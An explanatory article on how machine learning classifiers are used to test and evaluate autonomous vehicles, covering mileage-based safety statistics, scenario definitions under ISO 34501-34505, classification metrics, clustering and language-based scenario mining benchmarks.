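# Machine Learning Classifiers in the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles

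## How autonomous vehicles are tested, and what classifiers do in the process

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for all or part of a journey. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. Before an ADS carries the public, developers, regulators and independent assessors need evidence of how it behaves in traffic. Machine learning classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort things into classes, help produce that evidence. Testers use them to find particular situations in driving recordings, predict which simulated tests will end badly, estimate how often a vehicle fails, and sort its failures by cause.

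The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that systems up to level 2 only assist a human driver, while systems from level 3 upwards perform the whole driving task. At levels 3 and 4, they do so only within an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which the developer designed the system. A robotaxi's ODD might include the surface streets of one city in sun and rain, but exclude motorways and snow. The ODD also determines which conditions testing has to cover.

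### The mileage argument

The most direct way to test an ADS is to drive it in traffic and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive for the count to be statistically meaningful. Their benchmark was human driving in the United States, which resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

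If R is the probability of driving one mile without a fatal failure, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. When Rⁿ is 5%, a fleet that drives n miles without a death has shown with 95% confidence that its reliability is at least R. In general, the confidence is C = 1 − Rⁿ, so the required distance is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. By the same reasoning, a single death along the way raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

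Stronger claims require far more driving. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing an ADS is 20% better than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Safer systems need even more miles because they produce fewer events to count. Claims about more common events need fewer miles. For example, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show with 95% confidence that an ADS's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

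The robotaxi operator Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study with a similar result, 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Mileage has thus been informative about injuries, but Waymo still considers its total too small for a statistical test of the fatality rate.

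Crash counts can show how a fleet has performed, but all of this driving also took place after the cars had gone into service, too late to settle whether they were safe to deploy. A developer deciding whether to release a new software version has no driverless miles for that version. Even afterward, most of Waymo's comparisons pool many releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each. The miles also don't carry over to a different ODD. Waymo's current cities see little snow, so its record doesn't show how safely its cars would drive in snow.

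### Testing by scenario

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods alongside road driving, including simulation and scenario testing. Most miles are uneventful, so scenario-based testers choose the situations that matter and vary them deliberately. A scenario is a stretch of driving described by its road, its road users and how they move over time. For example, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers involved with their own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

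*Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023) compares three settings in which testers run scenarios: simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Simulation is cheap to repeat and puts nobody at risk, so it suits testing collisions and near-collisions. The software can run alone against a simulated vehicle and world, or engineers can connect real sensors and control units to the simulation. Simulation's weakness is realism, both in the vehicle's dynamics and in what its sensors would detect. On a closed track, the real vehicle meets real obstacles under controlled conditions, but cost and space limit how complicated the traffic can be. Public roads provide real traffic, but testing there is slow and expensive, and testers cannot produce rare events on demand.

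Testers combine simulation, track tests and road tests. They use recordings from the road in simulations, and can use track tests to check whether the vehicle behaves as it did in the simulator. Regulators also combine these methods. UNECE, the United Nations commission responsible for international vehicle rules, has separate annexes for track tests and public-road tests in its Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping systems. Wider UN rules on automated driving followed in 2026.

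### From a sentence to a test case

A "scenario" can be anything from a phrase to a full table of numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguished three levels of description to address conflicting practical needs, and much of the field has adopted its terms. Experts who discuss hazards early in a project need descriptions in words, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of physical quantities, and a simulator needs one exact value for each quantity.

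In a cut-in, a car from a neighbouring lane moves in front of the vehicle under test. A *functional scenario* describes this in a sentence, such as "On a motorway, the test vehicle drives in the left lane, and a car ahead of it in the middle lane moves into its path."

A *logical scenario* describes a situation with parameters instead of words and gives each parameter a range. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), a paper on speeding up simulated tests, the test vehicle starts at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The other car starts 30 to 110 metres ahead at 20 to 30 metres per second, and a further parameter sets how long its lane change takes.

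A *concrete scenario* fixes every value. A tester might choose a gap of 70 metres, a speed of 20 metres per second for the other car and a lane change of 3 seconds. A test vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second would gain 10 metres every second and draw level after 7 seconds if neither car changed speed.

A concrete scenario becomes a test case when the tester adds a criterion for passing. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) counts a cut-in as an accident if the gap between the two vehicles falls below 1 metre. Legal criteria have more conditions. Under the 2021 text of Regulation No. 157, available on the legal database Lexploria, an automated vehicle must avoid colliding with a car that cuts in only if, among other conditions, the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a defined reference point.

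The choice of parameters matters as much as their values. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) describes a cut-in using only the distance between the vehicles when the lane change happens and the rate at which that distance is changing, so a slow drift across the line and a sharp swerve can count as the same scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) discusses a version with the forward speeds of both vehicles and the sideways speed of the car that cuts in. The sideways speed distinguishes the drift from the swerve.

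However, more parameters mean more tests. If the gap varies in steps of 1 metre, the other car's speed varies in steps of half a metre per second, and the lane change can take ten different durations, the logical scenario above yields 17,010 concrete scenarios for one manoeuvre on one road.

These tests carry different weights in a safety estimate because some combinations of values rarely occur on the road. *Testing Scenario Library Generation* used 414,770 cut-ins from a University of Michigan driving programme to estimate how common each combination is. To calculate the crash rate for cut-ins, the tester adds up the frequencies p(x) of all combinations x in which the ADS crashes.

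### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier takes a description of one item and returns one label from a fixed set. For example, the item might be ten seconds of recorded driving, described by the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the labels might be "cut-in" and "no cut-in". An engineer can write such a classifier by hand, for instance as a rule that returns "cut-in" when a vehicle crosses the lane marking less than 50 metres ahead.

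Machine learning replaces the handwritten rule with examples. The developer collects many recordings, each with a reference label that counts as correct and usually comes from a person or a rule. A typical model starts with arbitrary weights and computes a score between 0 and 1 for each example. The training program measures how far the scores are from the reference labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developer then sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and every recording that scores above it gets the label "cut-in". The developer keeps some labelled recordings out of training and evaluates the model on those, because a model can do well on its training examples simply by memorizing them.

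A confusion matrix sets the classifier's output against the reference labels. Suppose that a developer tries a cut-in classifier on 1,000 held-out recordings, of which 100 contain a cut-in:

| | Flagged as cut-in | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: cut-in | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Reference label: no cut-in | 30 | 870 | 900 |

*Recall* is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 90 of 120, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-cases that the classifier wrongly flags, here 30 of 900, or 3.3%. Precision and the false-positive rate both reflect the same 30 mistakes, but they divide by different totals. Precision drops when true cases are rarer in the data, even if the classifier has not changed.

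The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here. It is low if either precision or recall is low. Plain accuracy, the share of all recordings labeled correctly, is 96% in this example, but this makes the classifier look better than it is, because a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%. F1 avoids this problem but gives missed cut-ins and false alarms the same weight, and in testing the two are seldom equally serious. A developer can adjust the balance between them by moving the threshold; a lower threshold catches more cut-ins but produces more false alarms.

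### Four jobs for classifiers

Testers automate judgements of this kind mainly because there are so many tests. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) describes work on a scenario database for type approval, the official approval of a vehicle model. Myers and Saigol considered manual review of results far too slow and probably too subjective to be the main tool. They used rules written in program code, without machine learning. Learned classifiers become attractive where nobody can write a good rule, or where running every test would cost too much.

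Most test programmes start by labelling scenarios. A classifier labels each stretch of a recorded drive that matches a scenario, such as a "cut-in". Testers use the labels to build collections of test scenarios and to measure exposure, which is how often a vehicle encounters a given scenario per hour or per kilometre. If the classifier misses cut-ins, the measured exposure is too low, and the missed ones may well be the unusual cases that testers most want.

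*Predicting test outcomes* means estimating whether the ADS will pass or fail a test before running it. A team could simulate 1,000 of the 17,010 cut-ins above, train a classifier on the results, and use its remaining computing time to simulate cut-ins where the classifier predicts failure. A false alarm wastes one simulation, but a missed failure may leave a dangerous weakness in the ADS undiscovered.

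*Locating the boundary of failure* uses similar models for a different purpose. The failing cut-ins tend to lie together in the space of possible values, for instance where the gap is short and the other car is slow, and a classifier can approximate the edge of that region. The region and the frequency of each combination of values together give an estimate of how often the ADS would fail on the road. A slightly misplaced edge among common cut-ins can distort this estimate more than a gross error among very rare ones.

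*Categorizing failures* means assigning each failure a cause, such as perception, prediction, planning or localization. The classifier uses data from a failed test or a written report of a disengagement (a switch from automated to manual driving during a road test). The confusion matrix has a row and a column for each category, and each category has its own precision and recall. The label affects which engineers investigate the failure, so a systematic error can send them to the wrong part of the system.

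### Classifiers inside the vehicle

An ADS contains classifiers of its own. Tang and colleagues describe the usual design as a chain of modules for sensing, perception, planning and control, in which the perception module uses deep neural networks to detect lanes, traffic lights and other road users. These networks run in real time and the vehicle acts on their output, so if one fails to recognize a pedestrian, the vehicle may hit that person.

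A classifier used in testing usually runs after the drive, so it has no time pressure and can use the whole recording, including what happened after the moment being classified. For example, it is much easier to tell whether a car at the lane marking was changing lanes when the next five seconds are available. The classifier does not control the vehicle, but its mistakes can make an ADS look safer or more dangerous than it is.

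The test classifier is not fully separate from the system under test when it relies on the vehicle's own perception. Many driving logs store the perception module's output as a list of surrounding objects with their positions and speeds, which is far easier to search than raw video. But if perception missed a motorcycle that cut in, a classifier that reads only this list cannot label the cut-in. The classifier then repeats the ADS's error, and the scenarios missing from the test collection are those in which the ADS failed to detect something.

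Published safety figures can also depend on the vehicle's own sensors. Waymo reports that in 41% of its crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each party's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. It estimates that change with a crash model that uses data from its own vehicle's sensors. The figure may be right, but an outsider would need a separate measurement to check it. Scenario labels can be checked against a second set of sensors outside the ADS, or by people watching the raw video, which takes many hours. This is hardly a problem in simulation, because the simulator has the exact position of every road user, whether or not the ADS has detected it.

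## What a scenario label is

Anyone who checks a cut-in label against raw video has to know what counts as a cut-in. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives testers of level 3 and higher systems a common vocabulary for such questions in its standards ISO 34501 to 34505. ISO 34501 (ISO, 2022) defines a scene as a snapshot of everything of interest at one moment, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes, usually including the vehicle under test. A scenario begins with a trigger, which in ISO's example is a pedestrian starting to cross the street ahead of the vehicle.

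ISO 34504 (ISO, 2024) builds scenario labels from tags such as "changing lane" or "heavy rain". A *scenario category* is a collection of one or more tags, and a scenario belongs to the category if it has all of them. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) treats a scenario as a quantitative description of one stretch of driving, while a category such as "cut-in" is qualitative and covers every possible cut-in.

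A usable label consists of the category name, a time span, and the road users involved. If a recording has eight cars in it, a second person needs a label such as "cut-in, from 12.4 to 14.9 seconds, by car 37, ahead of the test vehicle" to check which car cut in and when. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives a scheme for tying tags to participants. A plain list of tags is enough for "driving on a straight road", but when several vehicles are involved, the tester groups the tags by vehicle. Otherwise the tags "bus", "car" and "changing lane" would not show which vehicle changed lane. For a category such as "cut in at merging lanes", the tester also puts the tags in order of time.

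### Labels can overlap

ISO's categories can overlap. A drive through heavy rain at noon belongs to "daytime", "heavy rain" and the category that requires both tags. Even neighbouring tags can apply together, so a vehicle can be both a "passenger car" and a "disabled (broken-down) vehicle". *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) also allows overlap, unlike earlier schemes, but *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) arranges tags in trees and makes those in the same layer mutually exclusive.

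With exclusive labels, a classifier assigns one label to each stretch of driving, and the shares of all labels add up to 100%. With overlapping labels, it makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, each with its own confusion matrix. The shares can then add up to more than 100%, and a tester who adds the exposure of "cut-in" to that of "heavy rain" counts cut-ins in heavy rain twice.

### Labels, measurements, scores and verdicts

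ISO does not define most tags numerically. One illustration in ISO 34504 shows a bus and six cars spread along the lane beside it. The rearmost car is clearly not in front of the bus and the foremost clearly is, but the other four may or may not count as in front, depending on whether the tester compares front bumpers, rear bumpers or centres. Similarly, a tester may apply the tag "faster" at any higher speed, or only when a vehicle has exceeded some threshold for at least a second. Two databases that follow the standard can therefore attach the same tag to different events.

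A *parameter value* can change while the label stays the same. A cut-in is still a cut-in whether the gap is 8 metres or 20 metres, unless the definition limits the gap.

A *criticality score* ranks scenarios by danger. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) defines prospective criticality as a measure of the number and weight of the risk factors in a scenario. One possible measure is a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected relative speed at impact. Testers can estimate prospective criticality before running a test, and the result may differ between two systems with different ODDs. The label "cut-in" implies no particular score, since a car can cut in with plenty of room.

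The word "critical" has a second meaning in the series. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a framework for safety evaluation on limited-access highways, defines a critical scenario as any scenario with at least one risk factor, so criticality is binary. In a *hazardous* scenario, harm occurs unless someone or something other than the ADS prevents it. That label depends on the ADS as well as the traffic, because the same cut-in may be hazardous for one ADS and harmless for another.

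A *pass/fail label* applies to a single run of a test case. ISO 34504 includes the tags "collided" and "did not collide", which describe what happened in an observed scenario. They are not pass/fail labels, because an ADS that later faces the same scenario in simulation may do better or worse.

ISO 34505 also explains why exposure depends on labels. When parameters are continuous, any exact combination of values has probability zero. Only a set of scenarios can have an exposure above zero, and the label determines which scenarios are in the set.

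### Definition by formula

Engineers can fix the meaning of a label by writing it as a logical formula that a computer checks. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues did this for city driving in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023). Their program reads a map and the type, position and speed of every road user in each scene. It first cuts each drive into segments, one for each junction or stretch of road between junctions.

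The formulas use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, ◇ means "in at least one scene from now on". In slightly simplified notation, the formula for a lane change is:

changedLane(v) := ↓[l = v.lane] ◇(l ≠ v.lane)

The arrow stores the lane of vehicle v in the first scene of the segment under the name l. The rest of the formula is true if v is in a different lane in some later scene. Another operator covers features that hold most of the time. For instance, a vehicle counts as driving through a junction if its road is part of a junction in at least 80% of the scenes. Schallau and colleagues wrote 51 formulas of this kind.

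They then arranged the features in a tree, with a formula on each branch. The program starts at the root and follows every branch whose formula is true of the segment. The features it reaches make up the segment's *scenario class*. Because "lane change" sits below "multi-lane road", the program never checks for lane changes on a road with one lane. Each node also specifies how many of its children may apply, such as exactly one, all or any number.

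These limits determine how many classes the tree allows. A feature with no children has a count of 1. For any other node, the program takes each permitted selection of children, multiplies the counts of the selected children, and adds up the results. For example, if "road type" permits exactly one of three types, its count is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If "events" permits any selection from "oncoming traffic" and "pedestrian crossing", including neither, its count is 4. A root that requires both nodes then has 3 × 4 = 12 classes.

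Coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number the tree allows. If the test drives show 6 of the 12 classes, coverage is 50%, no matter how often each class occurred.

Schallau and colleagues tried this on 100 five-minute runs in the driving simulator CARLA. They treated each vehicle in turn as the test vehicle, which gave them 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. A small tree, limited to the roads and how the vehicle drove on them, reached 100% coverage. The full tree, which also included other road users, weather and time of day, reached 26% on the same driving, so a coverage figure means little to a reader who does not know the tree.

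It also doesn't show how unevenly the driving is spread across classes. In a tree that combined roads with other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for 75% of the segments. Reaching 100% is not always possible, because the calculation includes every combination within the limits, even those that cannot occur on the roads. On the three maps, only one junction had a yield sign, and it was on a small side road, so the program never found a yield sign together with heavy traffic.

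An exact formula can still fail to match what a person would see on the road. Schallau and colleagues checked their formulas with handwritten test cases and by watching rendered videos, but did not score them against drives labelled by people. They also had perfect position data from a simulator. De Gelder and colleagues wrote similar rules for real recordings. In one case, glare near a flyover hid the lane markings during a lane change, and their program filled the gap with the next available measurement. They also needed an "unclear" tag for cars whose measured position was both left of the lane's left line and right of its right line.

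### Definition by example

People can also define a label by marking examples. Annotators watch recordings and note when each cut-in starts and ends. This works for events that are easy to recognize but hard to describe, such as a driver hesitating before merging. However, the resulting definition isn't written down. If a team changes what counts, annotators have to go through the recordings again, whereas Schallau and colleagues' program classified all 1,104 hours in about two hours.

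Annotators do not always agree, so a team can have two people label the same recordings independently. For rare events, raw agreement has the same weakness as plain accuracy, and Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of recordings on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged recordings at random, at their own usual rate. If each person flags 100 of 1,000 recordings as cut-ins, and 80 of those flags are on the same recordings, they agree on 960 recordings, or 96%. Agreement by chance would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is 0.78.

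If the first person's labels are the reference, the second person has a recall of 80%. A classifier that scores 90% against the same labels may have learned the first person's habits rather than a better idea of what a cut-in is. Two people can also agree that a cut-in happened but disagree about when. If one marks 12.0 to 15.0 seconds and the other 13.0 to 15.5, their intervals overlap for 2 of the 3.5 seconds that at least one of them marked, or 57%.

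### Definition by clustering

Kruber, Wurst and Botsch (2020), in *An Unsupervised Random Forest Clustering Technique for Automatic Traffic Scenario Categorization*, used an algorithm to group unlabeled traffic scenarios. They simulated traffic at eight sites in Ingolstadt, Germany, and on the A9 motorway, and kept 22,519 two-second encounters in which two vehicles were about to collide or came very close. Ten features describe each encounter: both vehicles' speeds at the start and end, whether each braked, the angle between them, the curvature of the road, the speed limit and the number of lanes.

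The method uses a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts items by a series of questions, such as "Is the speed above 60 km/h?", until every item is in a final group, called a leaf. A random forest is normally trained on labelled examples, but Kruber and colleagues trained theirs to separate the real encounters from imaginary ones spread evenly over the range of each feature. At every question, the algorithm assumes that the group being split contains equal numbers of real and imaginary encounters. The best splits separate regions with many real encounters from regions with few, so similar encounters tend to stay together.

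The *proximity* of two encounters is the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. If this happens in 150 of 200 trees, the proximity P is 0.75. The algorithm converts P to a distance, √(1 − P), which is 0.5 here, and then merges the closest encounters step by step into larger groups. One setting controls how early the trees stop splitting, and stopping earlier produces larger leaves and broader clusters.

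The result is a table of proximities, drawn as an image in which the clusters appear as unnamed bright squares. Kruber and colleagues interpreted the clusters by looking at the feature values in each one. In one group, the test vehicle was hit or nearly hit from the side on a fairly straight road at a crossing. In the second, it was turning, and the third consisted of side crashes at roundabouts. They noted that tests at a single crossing with varied vehicle paths could supply data for all three, so the algorithm's groups are not always the ones a test engineer wants.

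Engineers also use judgement earlier, when they choose the features and the stopping point. For instance, the traffic simulator had no weather data, so no cluster could separate wet roads from dry ones. Once engineers have interpreted the clusters, they can use them as reference labels to train an ordinary classifier, with far less annotation. But the proximity table limits the size of the dataset, since 22,519 encounters already require about 507 million entries.

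### Hard cases

The start of a cut-in is a matter of convention. De Gelder and colleagues' program detects when a car crosses the lane line, then traces its path back to the point where it was barely moving sideways. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, measure from the crossing itself. In one cut-in they replayed from Waymo's public driving data, the gap was 12.0 metres at the onset of the lane change, 7.6 metres at the crossing and 5.0 metres once the car had merged. On their scale, a gap of 10 metres or more is low severity and one of 5 to 10 metres is moderate, so this cut-in is low severity if measured from the onset and moderate if measured from the crossing.

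Their published figures show how easily such definitions can be applied inconsistently. Over 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's vehicles, the median gap at the crossing was 7.58 metres, but the median of the smallest gap during the lane change was 12.10 metres. This is impossible if both figures follow the stated definitions, because the period for the smallest gap includes the crossing, so the smallest gap can't be larger than the gap at the crossing. Their rule also requires the other car to be within 25 metres, so it excludes a car that enters 30 metres ahead, which a rule with a 50-metre limit would include.

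Suppose a driver starts to change lanes, crosses the line and then turns back. ISO 34504 has a tag for this, "swerving", which covers a road user that moves partly into the next lane without changing lanes. Schallau and colleagues' formula returns "lane change" if the car's recorded position is in the other lane for even one scene, whether or not the car goes back. The crossing also triggers De Gelder and colleagues' rule. Alhuraish and colleagues require the car to end up within 1.5 metres of the centre of the new lane, so their data leave out aborted attempts. An aborted lane change may be one of the more demanding events for an ADS, which has to react before the other driver's intention is clear.

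Similarly, one common usage distinguishes overtaking, in which a driver pulls out, goes by and moves back in, from passing, in which the driver stays in a faster lane throughout. ISO 34504 has no single tag for either among its road-user actions, so a tester has to combine tags for position, speed and lane changes in the right order. In Schallau and colleagues' data, about 50 segments on multi-lane roads were labeled "overtaking", and none was also labeled "lane change". Their lane-change formula detects any departure from the starting lane, so the vehicle evidently stayed in its lane every time. A tester who used the narrower meaning of "overtaking" would label all of these segments "passing".

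A person walking a bicycle fits neither of ISO's groups for pedestrians and cyclists. The pedestrian tags include "person pushing stroller" and "person in wheelchair", but there is no tag for a person pushing a bicycle. "Cyclist" is broad enough to include motorcycles and skateboarders. ISO allows testers to add a tag or combine existing ones, and a new tag under "pedestrian" seems better here because the person moves at walking pace. If a cyclist dismounts during the recording, the label has to change at that moment, so labels need time spans.

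Events can also overlap. If one car cuts in from the left and another from the right a second later, labels with their own time spans and participants record two cut-ins. ISO's role tags can also show that the first car briefly led the test vehicle before the second took its place. Schallau and colleagues' tree keeps only one class for each segment, which lasts 35 seconds on average. Two lane changes in a segment count as one, and a segment where a pedestrian crosses in the fifth second gets the same class as one where the pedestrian crosses during the lane change in the thirtieth. This level of detail is acceptable for a rough survey of what a test fleet has met, but not for counting exposure or finding combinations that are hard to handle.

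### Can a set of labels be complete?

In *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Erwin de Gelder points out that developers cannot consider every conceivable scenario because the variety is unlimited. He proposes that they instead cover every category, with enough scenarios in each. The strength of that argument depends on the list of categories.

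A label set is complete in a weak sense if every situation gets a tag. ISO 34504 achieves this for sideways movements with the tag "other", which covers any that fit nowhere else. Testers also need labels that separate all the situations that make a difference to the ADS. If a label set has no tag for low sun, a drive into glare falls in the same class as an ordinary drive, and coverage can reach 100% without any test in glare. Adding the missing tag as an optional feature of every class improves the label set but doubles the number of classes, so coverage falls unless the existing drives include each observed class both with and without low sun.

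A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next recording belongs to an unseen class. It divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the total number of recordings. If 20 classes have appeared once each in 10,000 recordings, the chance is about 0.2%. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving. It also covers only classes that the labels can tell apart, so it would not reveal that the labels leave out low sun.

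Testers have to look outside the list to find such gaps. ISO 34502 makes the search for unknown hazardous scenarios a separate task, alongside the analysis of known risk factors. Kruber and colleagues suggest that any scenario that fits no existing cluster should start a new one, though they had not yet determined how different it must be.

The main argument for a fixed taxonomy is that it makes scenario collections easier to compare. ISO notes that accident databases in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and elsewhere already have categories, but that these generally differ between databases. Common tags would let testers combine such collections and relate an ODD to a manageable list of categories. If an assessor fixes the list in advance, a developer also cannot redraw the classes after seeing which ones its vehicle fails.

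One argument against a fixed list of scenario categories is that, as ISO itself notes, the best way to arrange scenarios in a hierarchy depends on the application. Broad categories mix situations that call for different behaviour, while narrow ones leave few examples in each. A fixed list also reflects what its writers expected to matter, so it can miss the unexpected situations that testers most need to find. Even when teams use the same category names, their data are not comparable if one team measures the gap at the start of a lane change and another measures it when the vehicle crosses the lane marking.

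The objection about measurement is the easiest to answer, because developers can publish the exact rule, with its thresholds and version number, alongside each label. The list of labels needs to be able to grow to handle surprises. A reasonable compromise is to keep the broad tags fixed, let developers add narrower ones beneath them, and have people regularly review the recordings filed under "other". When the list changes, developers can rerun the old drives under the new version and report coverage under both versions.

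## Labelling recorded drives with learned models

Once a team has chosen its labels, it has to attach them to its recordings, but a fleet records far more driving than people can watch. *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026), a paper on searching driving logs, reports that a single vehicle can produce terabytes of data per hour. Handwritten rules can handle that volume, but an engineer has to write a new one for every label. Learned models do part of that work, and in the newest systems an engineer only has to type a description such as "car braking while changing lanes".

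### From sensor log to label

A sensor log contains time-stamped camera images, the recording vehicle's position on a detailed map, and usually distance measurements from a laser scanner (lidar). A detector finds the objects in each frame and draws a three-dimensional box around each one, but it does not link boxes of the same object across frames. A tracker links them by predicting where each known object should be in the next frame, matching these predictions to the new boxes, and giving each matched box its object's ID. The result for each object is a *track*, a table of its class, position, size and heading at each moment.

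The labeller's input is the tracks, features computed from them (such as speed, lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead), or the video itself. It predicts when the label applies and joins neighbouring moments into an interval with a start and end time. Most systems also clean the output, for instance by widening very short intervals so that a label doesn't switch on and off during one manoeuvre.

### Classifiers with a fixed list of classes

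Early learned models could only assign labels from a fixed list. In *Unsupervised and Supervised Learning with the Random Forest Algorithm*, Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2020) described each of 5,131 simulated motorway scenarios by 47 features and grouped the scenarios with their unsupervised method. They picked out 100 clusters by eye and used them as reference labels to train a random forest to classify new scenarios. Each tree votes for a class, and the scenario stays unlabelled unless the winning class reaches a minimum share of the votes.

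On a second set of simulated scenarios, the forest assigned 34% to a class at the standard threshold, 81% at half that threshold and 98% at a quarter of it. Kruber and colleagues did not report how many of these assignments were correct, so the figures measure only how the threshold affects the number of labels.

Neural sequence models later removed the need to design features by hand, because they learn their own summary of the motion from successive positions and speeds. Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, object that some learned methods need more data and retraining for every class not in the original list. This is a serious drawback when a new safety question comes up and a team wants to search its recorded drives.

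### Searching by description

Language models can label scenarios that are not on the closed list. *Scenario mining* means finding the stretches of a log that match a written description. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) presents the main benchmark for this task. The benchmark pairs 10,000 descriptions with 1,000 driving logs of 15 to 20 seconds from Argoverse 2, a public dataset recorded in six US cities. For each description, a labeller must decide whether the scenario occurs in a log, when it occurs, and which tracked objects take part.

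Davidson and colleagues automated much of the work of writing 10,000 descriptions and finding every match, which would have taken too long by hand. They wrote 28 small functions, each testing for one thing, such as turning or being near another object. A language model combined these into programs and described each program in a sentence. The programs then searched Argoverse's annotated tracks for the matching objects and times. People who checked the code and watched clips of the matches found that the language model often reversed a relationship, for example by describing a car in front of bicycles as bicycles in front of a car.

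About a fifth of the descriptions are deliberately paired with logs that contain no match. Only 120 of the 10,000 descriptions come from people who watched the videos and noted behaviour that the functions could not easily express. The benchmark therefore favours labellers that use the same functions, and a good score is weaker evidence that a labeller can find the odd behaviour testers also look for.

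### Two ways to keep score

*HOTA-Temporal* measures whether a labeller found the right objects at the right times. HOTA stands for "higher order tracking accuracy". At a given strictness α, it combines two scores between 0 and 1:

HOTA(α) = √(DetA(α) × AssA(α))

DetA, the detection score, is the number of correctly flagged boxes divided by the sum of correct, missed and wrongly flagged boxes. AssA, the association score, measures how well the predicted tracks follow the same objects as the reference tracks. The strictness α determines how close a predicted box must be to the reference box to count as correct. In the Argoverse challenge, similarity falls from 1 when the box centres are identical to 0 when they are 2 metres apart, so α = 0.5 allows an error of 1 metre. The final score is the average over 19 values of α from 0.05 to 0.95, usually given as a percentage. "Temporal" means that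 an object counts only while the description is true of it.

Suppose a car turns right for 4 seconds and the evaluation samples the log twice a second, or 8 times during the turn. If a labeller flags the correct car for 6 seconds, including all of the turn, it produces 8 correct boxes and 4 false ones. DetA and AssA are both 8/12, so the score is 67% if the box positions are perfect. If the timing is also perfect but the tracker gives the car a new number halfway through the turn, DetA is 1 and AssA is 0.5, for a score of 71%.

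*Timestamp balanced accuracy* ignores which object the labeller flagged. It asks only whether each moment contains any matching object, and averages the recall with the share of negative moments that the labeller correctly leaves alone:

½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

TP and TN are the numbers of moments correctly labelled positive and negative, while FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and misses. In the first example, the labeller finds all 8 positive moments in a 15-second log and correctly labels 18 of the 22 negative moments, so it scores 91%. A labeller that flags every moment, or none, scores 50%. One that flags the wrong car for the right 4 seconds scores 100% on this metric and zero on HOTA-Temporal. *Log balanced accuracy* applies the same formula to whole logs.

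*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the challenge evaluation tries ten confidence thresholds for each description and keeps the one with the best HOTA score. This rule is generous, because a team searching unlabelled drives has no reference labels for choosing the best threshold.

### Why off-the-shelf vision-language models did poorly

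Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so they can relate a picture to a sentence. Davidson and colleagues tested two ready-made models, CLIP and GroundingDINO. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text. The researchers cropped each tracked object out of the camera images, used CLIP to compare the crops with the description, and kept objects that scored highly for more than half of their track. GroundingDINO draws boxes around whatever a text describes, and further software turned those boxes into three-dimensional tracks.

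CLIP scored 17.2 on HOTA-Temporal, and GroundingDINO scored 4.0. A deliberately crude method that kept every object of the right class, such as all cars, and ignored the rest of the description scored 19.2 using the same tracks as CLIP.

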